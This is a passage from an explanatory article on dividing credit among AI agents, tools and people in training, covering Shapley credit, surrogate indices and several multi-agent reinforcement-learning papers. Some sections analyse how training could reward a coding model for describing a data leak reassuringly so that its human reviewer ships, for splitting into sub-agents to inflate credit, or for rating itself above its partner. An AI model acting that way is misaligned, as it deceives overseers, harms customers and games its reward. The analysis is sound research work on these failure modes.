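Reusing the same luck can make it possible to compare actions with far fewer outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, the score is 100 times the result of a coin toss, plus 1 if the agent picks the better action. The coin gives the score a standard deviation of 50, so by the formula at the start of this section, comparing raw scores would take 16 × 2,500 = 40,000 outcomes. If a replay can keep the same toss, one comparison gives the difference of exactly 1. But the paper's algorithm draws new luck once the action has changed, so it can reuse only the luck in the situation or in steps the change doesn't affect.

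Li and colleagues prove that an agent trained on these credits receives the same average update as one trained on the original score. This is because the fully redrawn run contains no information about which action the agent took, so its score acts as a baseline. From this, they derive a theorem that the credits preserve the optimal policies.

Total credit has the same optimum as the score only if the trainer holds the baseline policy fixed while improving the agent. In training, the agent's own policy supplies the redrawn actions, so a redrawn run is as good on average as an original one. Total credit therefore averages zero for good and bad policies alike, so it can't be used to compare them.

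The paper also states the result about updates for any baseline policy, which seems too broad if each step learns only from its own credit. Suppose that an agent first picks a file format and then writes the code. It would earn 150 with the new format and 100 with the old one. The baseline policy always picks the old format and earns 100, but it would earn nothing writing code for the new one. The Shapley credit for picking the new format is the average of its effect when the agent writes the code, a gain of 50, and its effect when the baseline policy writes it, a loss of 100. The new format therefore gets a credit of −25 and the old one gets zero, although the new format is better for this agent. Using the agent's own policy as the baseline, as Li and colleagues do in training, avoids the problem.

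Their experiments used small artificial tasks. In one with 100 steps, only the first action affected the final reward, and every step added noise with a standard deviation ten times that effect. Their method learned the right action in all runs, while a basic policy gradient method succeeded in about 58% and PPO, a widely used variant, in about 5%. In another task, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while resisting an immediate reward for stopping. All methods started with one recorded success. Only Li and colleagues' method, combined with repeated training on the runs with the largest credits, still worked beyond ten steps.

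Without noise, several older methods matched or beat this one. In the task with the chain of choices, the new method also used 16 replays per run. It needed fewer original runs than its competitors but not less simulation in total.

### What a company would need

Replaying a run requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. A company can restart C from saved inputs, but it can't restart the market. It could model how customers respond to the software, but the credits would then be only as good as that model. Li and colleagues' independence assumption also rules out hidden influences that persist from one step to the next, such as an unrecorded recession.

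STAS doesn't need a simulator, but it needs thousands of completed runs and a full record of what each agent saw and did. For a human reviewer such as H, much of that information never enters a log. Chen and colleagues also assume that the final score is approximately a sum of rewards for individual steps, which suits a game in which a team scores points throughout better than a product in which one security flaw can wipe out the value of everything else.

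Delay also causes a problem because the model that receives the signal may no longer be the model that acted. Ben-Gal and Tong's gradient results assume they are the same. A trainer can correct for a change by multiplying the update by the new model's probability of producing the old output, divided by the old model's probability. This ratio becomes unmanageable for long texts. If the new model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old one did, the ratio is about 21,000, and if each is 1% lower, it is about 1/23,000.

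PPO limits the damage by ignoring further changes once an action's probability has moved by a set amount, 20% in Li and colleagues' experiments. This keeps updates from becoming too large, but a model that has changed a lot can then learn little from an old result. The company could freeze P and C until the sales figures arrive and then learn from many launches at once, but it would get only two updates a year.

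### Acting on early signs

The alternative is to train on something the company can measure sooner. In 2019, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early measurements into a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the late outcome. The company would first use old projects to learn how sign-ups, bug reports and first-month sales relate to revenue after six months. It could then calculate the index for a new project after one month and train on it instead of waiting for the six-month revenue.

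Early measurements can also be much less noisy. If an index captured the full effect of C's code on the outcome, and the company calculated it before market luck could affect it, the 36 units of market luck in the earlier table would disappear. With the best baseline, the number of outcomes needed would fall from 148 to 4.

The index gives the right answer if the early measurements capture every route by which the action affects the late result, and if the relationship between early and late results is the same as in the old projects. Suppose that C can take a shortcut that gets the product out sooner and raises first-month sign-ups from 100 to 110. In past projects, each first-month sign-up corresponded to revenue of 3, so the index rises from 300 to 330. But the shortcut also makes the database slow down as data accumulate, which reduces revenue in later months by 60 without affecting early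 sign-ups. Actual revenue is therefore 270, which is 30 less than without the shortcut, although the index predicted a gain of 30.

More data from the same old projects wouldn't correct this error. A load test in the first month might, because it measures the missing route directly. Training can also break the second condition. Sign-ups may have predicted revenue in the past because satisfied customers recommended the product. If a model learns to raise sign-ups by offering free trials to people who will never pay, the old relationship between sign-ups and revenue no longer holds.

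The company can train on the index after a month and, when the revenue arrives, train again on the revenue minus the index. The first signal favours the shortcut by 30 and the second counts against it by 60, which leaves the correct −30. The two signals always add up to the actual revenue, so a bad index causes only a temporary error if the model hasn't changed in the meantime. If it has changed, the first signal may already have taught C to take the shortcut in every project, and the second then has to correct a model that no longer tries anything else.

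## How do copies, tools and people enter the division?

Someone has to list the contributors before credit can be divided, and the credits depend on who or what is on the list and how many entries each gets. So far the company has listed one planner, one coder and one reviewer. But C might start copies of itself, call a search engine and a security scanner, and hand its code to a person whose behaviour depends on what C tells her.

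### One contributor or several?

Suppose a project worth 1 needs both A and B. Whoever arrives last completes it, and each arrives last in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

Suppose the accountant lists B's work as two parts, B1 and B2, and the project needs both. A, B1 and B2 are then all indispensable and get 1/3 each, so B's side gets 2/3. If B1 and B2 are instead copies and the project needs only one of them, A completes the project unless it arrives first, so A gets 2/3 and B's side gets 1/3. With k indispensable parts, B's side gets k/(k + 1), and with k interchangeable copies it gets 1/(k + 1).

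Recounting C has the same effect in the software team:

| How the accountant counts C | P | C's side | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coder | 80 | 230 | 50 |
| Two coders, both needed | 55 | 270 | 35 |
| Two interchangeable copies | 105 | 190 | 65 |

The product earns 360 in every row.

This matters for agents that start sub-agents, because they choose how many contributors there are. If the trainer rewards C with the total Shapley credit of its side, C gains 40 by splitting the job into two halves that are each useless without the other. Even if the extra coordination cut every group's earnings by 5%, lowering the outcome from 360 to 342, C's side would get 256.5 instead of 230. Adding a spare copy would lower the side's credit by 40, even though the spare might rescue the project if the other copy crashed.

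Copying has the opposite effect when the other contributor is a rival instead of a partner. Suppose A and B could each do the whole job alone, so each gets 1/2. If B adds a copy of itself, all three are interchangeable and get 1/3 each. B and its copy then have 2/3 between them, although the copy added nothing to the outcome.

### Rules that resist copying

A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by taking part under several identities. In 2005 Makoto Yokoo, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues showed that the Shapley value is not false-name-proof, which is a serious weakness on the internet, where new identities are very easy to create.

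Later work on *replication-robust* division deals with markets for data, where a seller can copy a data set and offer it twice. In 2019 Anish Agarwal, Munther Dahleh and Tuhin Sarkar proposed reducing each seller's Shapley value according to how closely its data resemble everyone else's. If the reduction halves a seller's credit for every other identical data set on offer, the two rivals get 1/4 each. If B adds a copy, its two data sets together get only 1/6, so copying doesn't pay. But half of the value goes to nobody even when both sellers are honest. B's copy also cuts A's credit from 1/4 to 1/12, so a seller could hurt a competitor while losing little credit itself.

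Existing rules also differ in how they react to splitting. For the project that needs both A and B, B's side gets:

| How the accountant counts B | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contributor | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two needed parts | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Two interchangeable copies | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

B's total Banzhaf index stays the same when B splits into B1 and B2 because the index weights all groups equally. For any group S of other contributors, B2 is already present half the time when B1 joins, and vice versa. When we add their average contributions, the terms in which only one of them is present cancel, leaving v(S with both) − v(S), which is what an undivided B would add. This holds exactly only for a split in two. Further splitting reduces B's credit, which totals 3/8 with three needed parts or three interchangeable copies.

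A more direct remedy is to divide the outcome among owners before dividing each owner's share among its parts. Guillermo Owen's two-stage version of the Shapley value, proposed in 1977, does this, and it gives B's side 1/2 however many parts that side has. To use it, the accountant must know which parts belong together. In the company's own system, the log records which agents C started, but a marketplace of independent agents may have no such record.

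### Copies that share their weights

Fairness among copies matters much less in training if the copies are instances of one model. They share the same *weights*, the parameters that training adjusts, so the trainer adds their updates together:

X₁ · ∇log π(a₁ | h₁) + X₂ · ∇log π(a₂ | h₂)

If both instances did the same thing in the same situation, their gradients are identical, so only the sum of their signals matters. Signals of 30 and 10 have the same effect as signals of 10 and 30, and neither instance retains its own share of the credit.

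If the instances acted differently, the split matters again. Suppose one tested its code and the other skipped the tests, and the model was equally likely to do either. Under the logistic rule used for C's careful and hasty code, signals of 30 for testing and 10 for skipping give a net update of 10 towards testing. Swapping the signals gives a net update of 10 away from testing. The trainer therefore needs to know which actions helped in which situations, but not which copy took them.

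When copies of a model share weights, giving each copy the full shared reward still produces a correct gradient. *CASI* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that when a single model writes several search queries in one answer, multiplying the update for every token by the score for the whole set gives a valid estimate of the gradient. Giving the full score to each of ten instances doesn't overcount the outcome, because a change in the shared weights changes the behaviour of all ten.

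If the model chooses how many copies to start, dividing the score by that number can train it to start too few. Suppose a run with two copies earns 100 and a run with four earns 120. If the divided score is the reward for that choice, the model gets 50 for two copies and 30 for four. Training then favours two copies, although four earn a higher total score.

An investigator may still need to know which instance deleted a database, since that instance's inputs may explain why. But if the cause is in the weights, every other copy is prone to the same mistake.

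### Credit for calling a tool

A tool such as a search engine or a security scanner can be a contributor in the table. An engineer can delete or replay its output, often more easily than an agent's. But if the trainer isn't adjusting the tool, the tool's credit is useful only for teaching agents when to call it.

A trainer that sets aside credit for the tool can therefore distort the agent's learning. Suppose a scan costs 3, and in one project out of ten it finds a flaw whose repair is worth 50. Scanning then yields an average net gain of 5 − 3 = 2 per project. The repair needs both the scanner and C, so the Shapley value splits the 50 equally between them. If the trainer subtracts the whole cost from C's reward but credits C with only half of the 50, C's average reward for scanning is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, and it learns to stop using a helpful tool. The trainer should credit C with the full 50.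 A company still has a reason to calculate the scanner's share if it pays the scanner's maker by results.

The same question arises for several calls to one tool. Cheng and colleagues at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu studied a model that rewrites a user's request as five search queries. Each query retrieves some advertisements. The system then merges the results, removes duplicates and holds an auction. Only the full set of queries gets a score.

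The method, CASI, runs each of the five queries once and stores the results. It then combines the stored results into all 31 non-empty sets of queries, scores each set with a fixed program that predicts its value, and uses the scores to calculate a Shapley value for each query. The words of a query get the score-based signal for the whole answer, plus a limited adjustment for whether that query's credit was above or below average. The adjustments sum to zero.

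Suppose there is room for only one advertisement, and one query finds an advertisement worth 10 while another finds one worth 9. Judged alone, the queries get 10 and 9. Their leave-one-out credits are 1 and 0, and their Shapley values are 5.5 and 4.5. CASI would make the same adjustment under all three rules, because the gap between the credits is always 1. With more queries, the gaps can differ between rules. Cheng and colleagues prove that with four or more queries, the Shapley values cannot in general be worked out from only what each query achieves alone, what the set achieves without each one and what the full set achieves. With five queries, those results leave out 20 of the 31 non-empty sets of queries.

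The credits were checked by replaying the auction for every set of queries on 1,200 requests. In the 1,171 requests that could be compared, 64.4% of pairs of queries were worth less together than the sum of their separate contributions, and 7.4% were worth more. The predicted credits were rough. When a query's contribution was not zero, the scoring program correctly predicted whether it was positive or negative only 59% of the time. The median cosine similarity to the Shapley values from the replays was 0.42 for CASI, 0.39 for judging each query alone and 0.23 for leave-one-out, where 1 means that two sets of credits have the same pattern.

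Leave-one-out probably did badly because it relies entirely on how much a query adds to the other four, which the scoring program predicted least accurately. With a different scoring program, CASI and judging each query alone did almost equally well, at about 0.60.

They then trained the model with three signals, in five runs each, and replayed the auction on 1,000 new requests:

| Training signal | Average auction value |
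|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 60.3 |
| Shared reward | 43.3 |
| Shared reward, adjusted by each query's value alone | 55.0 |
| Shared reward, adjusted by CASI | 66.7 |

Training with shared reward left the model worse than it was at the start, even though shared reward is gradient-correct. It is correct only for the training score, which came from the prediction program, while the final test used replayed auctions. The decline could be due to the program's errors, noisy updates or both. In a seven-day trial on 10% of the company's traffic, the model trained with CASI raised the main measure of value to advertisers by 3.51% over the existing system. The trial doesn't show how much of that gain came from the way CASI assigns credit.

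Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the adjusted signal is gradient-correct. One difficulty is that the model writes its queries in order. Deleting the first query's results leaves the other four queries unchanged, even though the model might have written them differently without the first. The method also requires rescoring stored results within moments, which is impossible when the outcome is six months of sales.

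### People as contributors or as part of the environment

Unlike a search engine, which can repeat a query, H cannot review the same code afresh, because she remembers the flaws she found. Her behaviour also changes with the models around her. If C's code has been sound fifty times in a row, she may read the next batch less carefully, so last year's estimate of her contribution may no longer apply.

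For payment and accountability, the company has to treat H as a contributor with her own credit. In training, she is part of C's *environment*, meaning everything outside the model that affects its results, because she has no parameters for the trainer to adjust. C's gradient depends on her reactions, so training rewards C for giving her useful information, but also for any other influence on her that raises the score.

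Suppose C's code contains a data leak. If C describes the risk plainly, H delays the release to fix it, and the product earns 340. If C describes the risk reassuringly, H ships at once and the product earns 350. The leak harms customers, but the sales figures don't reflect that harm, so the shared reward is 10 higher when C gives the reassuring description.

Giving H a share of the credit wouldn't solve this. If the same code would earn 330 without review, C's Shapley value in a team of two is the average of 330 and the actual result. C would therefore get 335 for the plain description and 340 for the reassuring one. A Shapley signal can also encourage C to duplicate H's checks even when this makes the team's result worse, because it rewards C for what it could earn alone. It favoured code that didn't rely on P's plan for the same reason.

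Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a different solution in 2022. They train an agent only on effects that do not pass through a "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's opinions. In the example, the trainer would calculate both results as if H had decided as she would after a plain description. Both descriptions would then earn 340, and C would have no incentive to reassure her.

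But this also removes the reward for useful advice. If C notices a different flaw and warns H, her repair might add 60 to sales. If the trainer holds her decision at what it would have been without the warning, C gets no credit for it. The trainer must therefore decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and be able to predict what H would have done without the unacceptable kinds.

### When should the AI have asked a person?

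Some systems let a model decide alone when it is confident and refer other cases to a person. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a way to assign responsibility for the errors of such a system. They compare it with one in which a person makes every decision:

blameworthiness = γ · max{0, P(error with the AI) − P(error with the person alone)}

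The factor γ, which is at most 1, reduces the blame if using the AI saves money or time. The formula applies to the general decision to introduce the AI. For a single error, the relevant questions are whether the person would have made it without the AI and whether the AI asked for help.

They tested this on a data set of 5,863 chest X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia. The rules and results were:

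| Would the person alone have been wrong? | Did the AI ask for help? | Errors | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 73 | The AI and the designer of the rule for asking |
| Yes | No | 83 | The AI and the designer of the rule for asking |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | The person |

Under the but-for test, the failure to ask caused only the 73 errors in the first row, 46% of the 158 total. Qi and colleagues hold the AI and the designer responsible for 156. They justify the additional 83 by the standard that a responsible AI should ask when a person might help, even if it turns out that asking would have changed nothing. This resembles judging a reviewer by what she should have known instead of by what happened.

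The "person" in this experiment was a second, stronger image-recognition model, so the researchers could easily calculate the counterfactual by running that model on every image. A real doctor might be tired or might be swayed by the AI's first guess. If the AI asks for help and its guess misleads a doctor who would have been right alone, the framework classes the error as avoidable and blames the AI and the designer, even though the AI did ask. It doesn't say how to divide responsibility between the AI and the designer.

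### How people and language models judge contributions

Someone has to use a record to assign credit, and people judge AI and human partners differently. In a 2025 survey about shared writing tasks by Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz, 155 knowledge workers gave an AI partner less credit than a human partner for equivalent contributions. Fang and Lee (2025) review related research in *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* and report that writers are far less likely to acknowledge help from AI than help from people.

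Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied blame in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*. They showed 50 people 16 simulated car journeys in which a driver and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. The driver had information about road closures, and the AI had information about traffic. Partway through, the driver decided who would drive the rest of the way. Participants then rated how responsible the driver and the AI each were, from 0 to 100.

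Participants held the driver more responsible than the AI overall. Their average ratings of the AI's responsibility rose with how long it had been driving, with a correlation of 0.96 across the journeys. For the driver, the correlation with driving time was only 0.38. A separate model ignored driving time and used how reasonable the opposite decision had looked and how likely it was to have worked. Its correlation with the driver's ratings was 0.83.

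The two journeys in each pair looked the same except for one traffic spot, which determined whether the opposite decision would have got them there on time. Ratings of the driver were about 6.5 points higher when it would have, but the 95% interval runs from −0.75 to 13.8, so the effect may be zero. The experiment also can't show that people blame humans more just for being human, because the driver always made the final decision about who drove.

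Language models may judge contributions by different standards from people, which matters if a company uses a model to assign credit from its logs. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, gave three models 55 scenarios in which two contestants try to lift a box together. If one contestant uses 80% of a maximum strength of 5 and the other uses 40% of a maximum strength of 10, both exert a force of 4. People in earlier studies gave more credit to the weaker contestant, who tried harder, but the language models gave both about the same.

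GPT-4's credit for successes correlated at 0.82 with a rule based only on force, and its blame for failures correlated at 0.71. People's judgements were closest to a rule that combined effort with how more or less effort would have changed the outcome, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.92. When people handed out bonuses instead, effort alone predicted their choices almost perfectly. The language models were from 2024, so current ones may judge differently.

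Neither standard measures what a contributor added. If the box weighs only 4, either contestant could have lifted it alone, so both have a leave-one-out contribution of zero. Rewarding effort makes sense for people, who can choose how hard to try, but as a training signal it could teach a model to produce long, laborious work.

### What people remember and what logs record

A company that waits six months before dividing credit may have to rely on people's memories. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how reliable these are after one week. They had 184 people propose 40 short solutions to practical problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and write a sentence about each. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and helped with half of the sentences. A week later, participants saw the sentences again and said where the idea and the wording had come from.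 Their estimated accuracy about the idea was:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so 37.7% accuracy means that people usually claimed the AI's idea as their own if they had written it up themselves. They also overestimated their accuracy about ideas by 12 percentage points. The task was artificial because participants had to paste the chatbot's ideas unchanged, while real projects mix contributions more thoroughly and last longer.

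Logs can correct some of these errors. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that breaks the goal of a conversation into specific requirements and uses a language model to trace who proposed or prompted each one. In 638 real conversations, the AI accounted for 11% to 26% of the influence on goals, depending on the type of task, and for almost all the execution. It influenced detailed requirements more than the overall aim.

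Ten people used the tool to review a trip they had planned with an AI. They lowered their ratings of their own part in carrying out the work by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's scores may have swayed participants, but nine of the ten said the tool showed them something they had not noticed.

A record of who proposed each requirement doesn't show how valuable the requirement was. In simulated projects, instructing the user to be vague raised the AI's share of the requirements from 31% to 70%, but the number of requirements had almost no correlation with the quality of the result. People can also draw different conclusions from the same log. When two graduate students used the tool to assess work that a student had done with an AI, one wanted to give it 0 and the other kept the original mark of 100.

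In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) argues that a record of contributions can't settle such questions on its own, because it doesn't show which uses of AI are legitimate, whether they should reduce someone's credit or who must answer for a mistake. Ye suggests identifying in advance the judgements that a particular person must understand and defend, such as a reviewer's verdict on a scientific paper. People may also record contributions less honestly if the records affect their pay or reputation. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms where journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy.

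Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Nobody Did This*, go further and suggest that the missing information may never have existed. If an idea took shape over twenty exchanges between a person and a model, it may never have belonged to just one of them. This is an argument in a workshop proposal, not an experimental finding, but it fits with how hard it is to divide an outcome when the contributors depend on one another. Even with a complete log of what P and C did, we still couldn't tell who deserves the extra 120 that they earn together.

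Even if a company knows how much of the work its AI did, it still doesn't know how much of the result to credit to the AI. To find out, it would have to compare what it achieved with what its staff would have achieved without the AI, possibly on different projects.

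## What have experiments on training teams of language models found?

When a task takes minutes and has an answer key, it is much easier to work out what would have happened without one contributor. The trainer can have the rest of the team answer again without that contributor and grade both answers. Several research groups have used such comparisons to train teams of language models, usually testing the method against shared reward.

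Shared reward still seems to be the usual choice. Li and colleagues, who trained the Thinker and the Solver, write that many existing methods update all agents from a common team signal. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) compares its method with five others that train teams, and none of the five estimates individual contributions. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* includes only a small number of multi-agent methods, which also suggests that shared reward is the usual choice. This evidence covers published methods, so it doesn't show how common shared reward is in working systems.

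### Hiding one worker's report

*Who Deserves the Reward?* comes from researchers at the ride-hailing company Didi and several universities. Their method, SHARP, trains a team that answers questions by searching the web and running code. A planner splits each question into subtasks and gives each subtask to a worker. A single model, Qwen3-8B in the main tests, plays every role under different instructions. The trainer calculates each agent's signal as follows:

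1. It grades the team's answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. For each worker, it hides that worker's report, has the planner answer again and grades the new answer. The worker's credit is the first grade minus the second.
3. The planner's credit is the average of its workers' credits, counting negative ones as zero, multiplied by a constant λ.
4. Each agent also gets a score for making valid tool calls.
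5. The signal is 0.9 times the team's grade, plus 0.9 times the agent's credit, plus 0.1 times its tool score.

If a worker has a perfect tool score, it can receive four different signals:

| Team's answer | Answer without the worker's report | Worker's credit | Worker's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 | 1.9 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 | −0.8 |

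The paper calls this credit an approximation to the Shapley value and gives the full formula. But the calculation uses only the worker's contribution to the full team, so this is leave-one-out credit.

For a worker, the first two parts of the signal equal 1.8 times the team's grade minus 0.9 times the grade without its report. If the worker can't influence the grade without its report, that grade is a valid baseline, and the average update points the same way as under shared reward. But the comparison keeps the other workers' reports. Suppose the first worker finds a name and the planner then asks the second worker about that name. The name still appears in the second report, so hiding the first report may not change the grade. The first worker then gets no credit for a necessary step, and the baseline depends on what it found.

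The planner's credit can discourage it from asking a second worker, even when doing so would improve accuracy. Suppose the planner can't answer a question alone, each worker finds the answer 60% of the time, and the planner recognises a right answer when it sees one. The planner succeeds 60% of the time if it asks one worker and 84% of the time if it asks two independent workers. But when both workers find the answer, neither is essential, so the planner gets no credit. Its credit averages 0.6λ with one worker and 0.24λ with two. If λ is 1, its signal before the tool score averages 1.08 with one worker and 0.97 with two, so training favours asking only one.

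The researchers trained the team on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. They tested it on 200 other MuSiQue questions and on three benchmarks that they had not used in training. The scores were:

| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained team | 38.23 | 27.53 | 7.42 | 32.18 | 26.34 |
| Single trained agent | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
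| Team with shared reward (MATPO) | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| Team with SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

The paper's headline figure, a 14.05% gain over multi-agent methods, is relative to the mean score of four other teams, one of which had no training. SHARP's gain over MATPO alone was 1.75 points, or 5.7%. Its largest lead, on MuSiQue, amounts to seven or eight questions out of 200.

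Planner credit and worker credit both seem to matter. MuSiQue accuracy was 47.6% when only the planner received credit, 48.0% when only the workers did, and 50.8% when both did. The extra grading nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, so the comparison with shared reward was not matched for computing time. The trained team did use fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100.

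Even after training with SHARP, hiding a worker's report usually didn't change whether the final answer was right. It turned a right answer into a wrong one in 13% of cases and a wrong answer into a right one in 4%. In the other 83%, the worker's individual credit was zero, so it learned only from the shared grade and its tool score.

One of the paper's examples of a harmful worker shows how much the credit depends on the answer key. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781, and the worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist. Without that report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican" and got a higher grade, so the worker received negative credit for accurate information.

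### Removing an agent or asking the agents

Li and colleagues compared two ways to assign credit to the Thinker and the Solver. Their first method, CCPO, credits the Thinker with the team's score minus the Solver's score when it works alone. CCPO can't credit the Solver this way, because there is no final answer without it. Instead, the Solver's signal combines the team's score with its own solo score, giving the team's score more weight when the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

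In the second method, SEPO, each agent rates itself and its partner. The trainer combines the ratings into two shares that add up to 1, then compares each share with that agent's average over several attempts at the same problem. If an agent's share is 0.7 and its average is 0.5, its signal changes from 1 to 1.04 for a right answer and from −1 to −1.04 for a wrong one. The signal therefore depends far more on whether the answer is right than on the ratings, which is sensible because language models often misidentified the failing agent in the TraceElephant tests.

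But a small adjustment may become large, because the training methods rescale the signals from several attempts at one problem to a standard spread. If every attempt is right, the signals differ only because of the ratings, and rescaling makes those differences as large as an ordinary gap between right and wrong answers. If the trainer also trains agents on the text of their ratings, they can then learn to rate themselves higher and their partners lower. When every attempt is wrong, the incentive reverses.

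Li and colleagues trained the agents on 7,500 maths problems and tested them on five sets of problems. They used two training methods, GRPO and GSPO, a variant that adjusts whole answers instead of individual tokens. Counting every combination of models and test set for which they reported both scores gives:

| Method compared with shared reward | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO with GRPO | 13 | 0 | 5 |
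| CCPO with GSPO | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| SEPO with GSPO | 6 | 6 | 3 |

With GRPO, CCPO improved all four models' accuracy on MATH500, the test closest to the training problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On AMC23, a small test where each problem is worth 2.5 points, its effect ranged from a loss of 12.5 points to a gain of 15. Each score comes from a single training run, and CCPO needed additional answers and grading. The results are encouraging for CCPO on MATH500 but don't establish that either method is generally better than shared reward.

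Better credit assignment also had little room to improve results, because the Solvers could answer most of the test problems without the Thinker's help. After training with CCPO, Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from three teams and tested them again on MATH500. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points for the smallest model and by only 1.4 and 1.6 points for the other two.

### Predicting outcomes instead of grading replays

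Replaying a task becomes expensive when each result is costly to grade. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, proposed a method for teams that work in a fixed order and see what earlier agents wrote. It doesn't delete anyone. It compares an agent's action with what that agent would typically have done, including how later agents would have reacted:

1. The team completes a batch of tasks, and each task gets one score.
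2. The trainer sorts each agent's outputs into categories and uses regression to estimate how much each category adds to the score.
3. For each agent, the trainer draws new continuations from the later agents, some following the agent's actual output and some following alternatives.
4. The regression predicts the score of every continuation, so nobody has to grade them.
5. The agent's credit is the average prediction after its actual output minus the average prediction after its alternatives.

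Suppose P is equally likely to write a detailed or a rough plan, and the regression assigns a value of 20 to a detailed plan and 0 to a rough one. C then writes either careful code, worth 60, or hasty code, worth 0. It writes careful code in 80% of cases after a detailed plan and 40% after a rough one. A detailed plan's own value is 10 above P's average of 10. It also raises the expected value of C's code to 48, which is 12 above the average of 36. P's total credit for a detailed plan is therefore 10 + 12 = 22. A method that held C's code fixed would leave out the 12 that comes from the plan's effect on C.

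The simplest regression assumes that the agents' contributions add up, which isn't true in the software team. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this weakness in a game where two agents earn 1 if they both pick even numbers or both pick odd ones, and lose 1 otherwise. No sum of separate values can represent that rule. With this regression, COSAC had an average shortfall of 0.144 during training, compared with 0.104 for shared reward, so dividing credit with a poor model of the outcome can be worse than not dividing it. Adding a value for each pair of actions reduced COSAC's shortfall to 0.084.

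They also varied the size of the team in simple simulated tasks with known rewards. One comparison method, C3, reruns the later agents and grades each result. All methods had the same budget of graded outcomes. The average shortfalls from the best achievable result, on a normalised scale, were:

| Agents | Shared reward | Graded replays (C3) | COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.244 | 0.125 |
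| 4 | 0.116 | 0.255 | 0.115 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.263 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.119 | 0.267 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.273 | 0.102 |

Shared reward was best with two agents, and COSAC's advantage grew from four agents onwards, much as removal credit helped in Ben-Gal and Tong's nine-agent test. Graded replays did worst because they used so much of the budget that fewer updates were possible.

The tests on language models were smaller. In the first, four copies of Qwen3-0.6B answered ten science questions in turn, and each agent saw the earlier answers. Deshmukh and colleagues chose questions on which the agents initially disagreed. They tried three team rewards, one for agreeing on the correct answer, one for the agents' individual correctness and one that mixed the two equally:

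| Team reward | Shared reward, average during training | COSAC, average during training | Shared reward, final | COSAC, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct agreement | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| Equal mix | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Individual correctness | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

COSAC had the highest average score under all three rewards, and its lead was larger when agreement counted. Shared reward had a slightly higher final score when only individual correctness counted. The standard errors of the final scores are around 0.03 to 0.04, so most of the final differences could be due to chance. The scores measure how fast the agents learned to answer these ten questions, not how well they would answer others.

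In the second test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser, all based on Qwen3-1.7B, wrote short programs. Only the final program received a score, the share of its tests that it passed. COSAC cut the average shortfall during training by 61% compared with shared reward, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the improvement in the average score. Without that task, the reduction was 24%. Both methods reached the same final score in 22 of 30 paired runs, so the benefit was mainly faster learning. COSAC's learning rate was four times its default to make up for its smaller signals, and neither method had been tuned on these tasks.

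### When averaging over groups did worse

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly compared Shapley-style credit with leave-one-out credit in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning*. They didn't change the models' weights, so the models could improve only through the text they received, as in Malenfant's CREDIT experiments.

In one experiment, three GPT-5 agents acted as medical specialists and discussed patients with rare diseases for up to three rounds. A coordinator then ranked ten possible diagnoses. Each remark got a score that combined a language model's rating of it with a share of the final result. Later rounds got a larger share, although a decisive finding could come in the first. The researchers turned the highest-scoring quarter of remarks from 30 cases into written advice and gave the specialists relevant pieces of it in later cases.

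They tried three ways to divide each round's share among the specialists. The simplest used the ratings alone. Difference rewards compared the group's score for that round with its score after replacing one specialist's remark with an empty one. The Shapley-style method averaged such differences over groups of specialists. The proportions of cases in which the correct disease appeared near the top of the list were:

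| Credit used to choose the advice | First | Top three | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings alone | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Difference rewards | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Shapley-style | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

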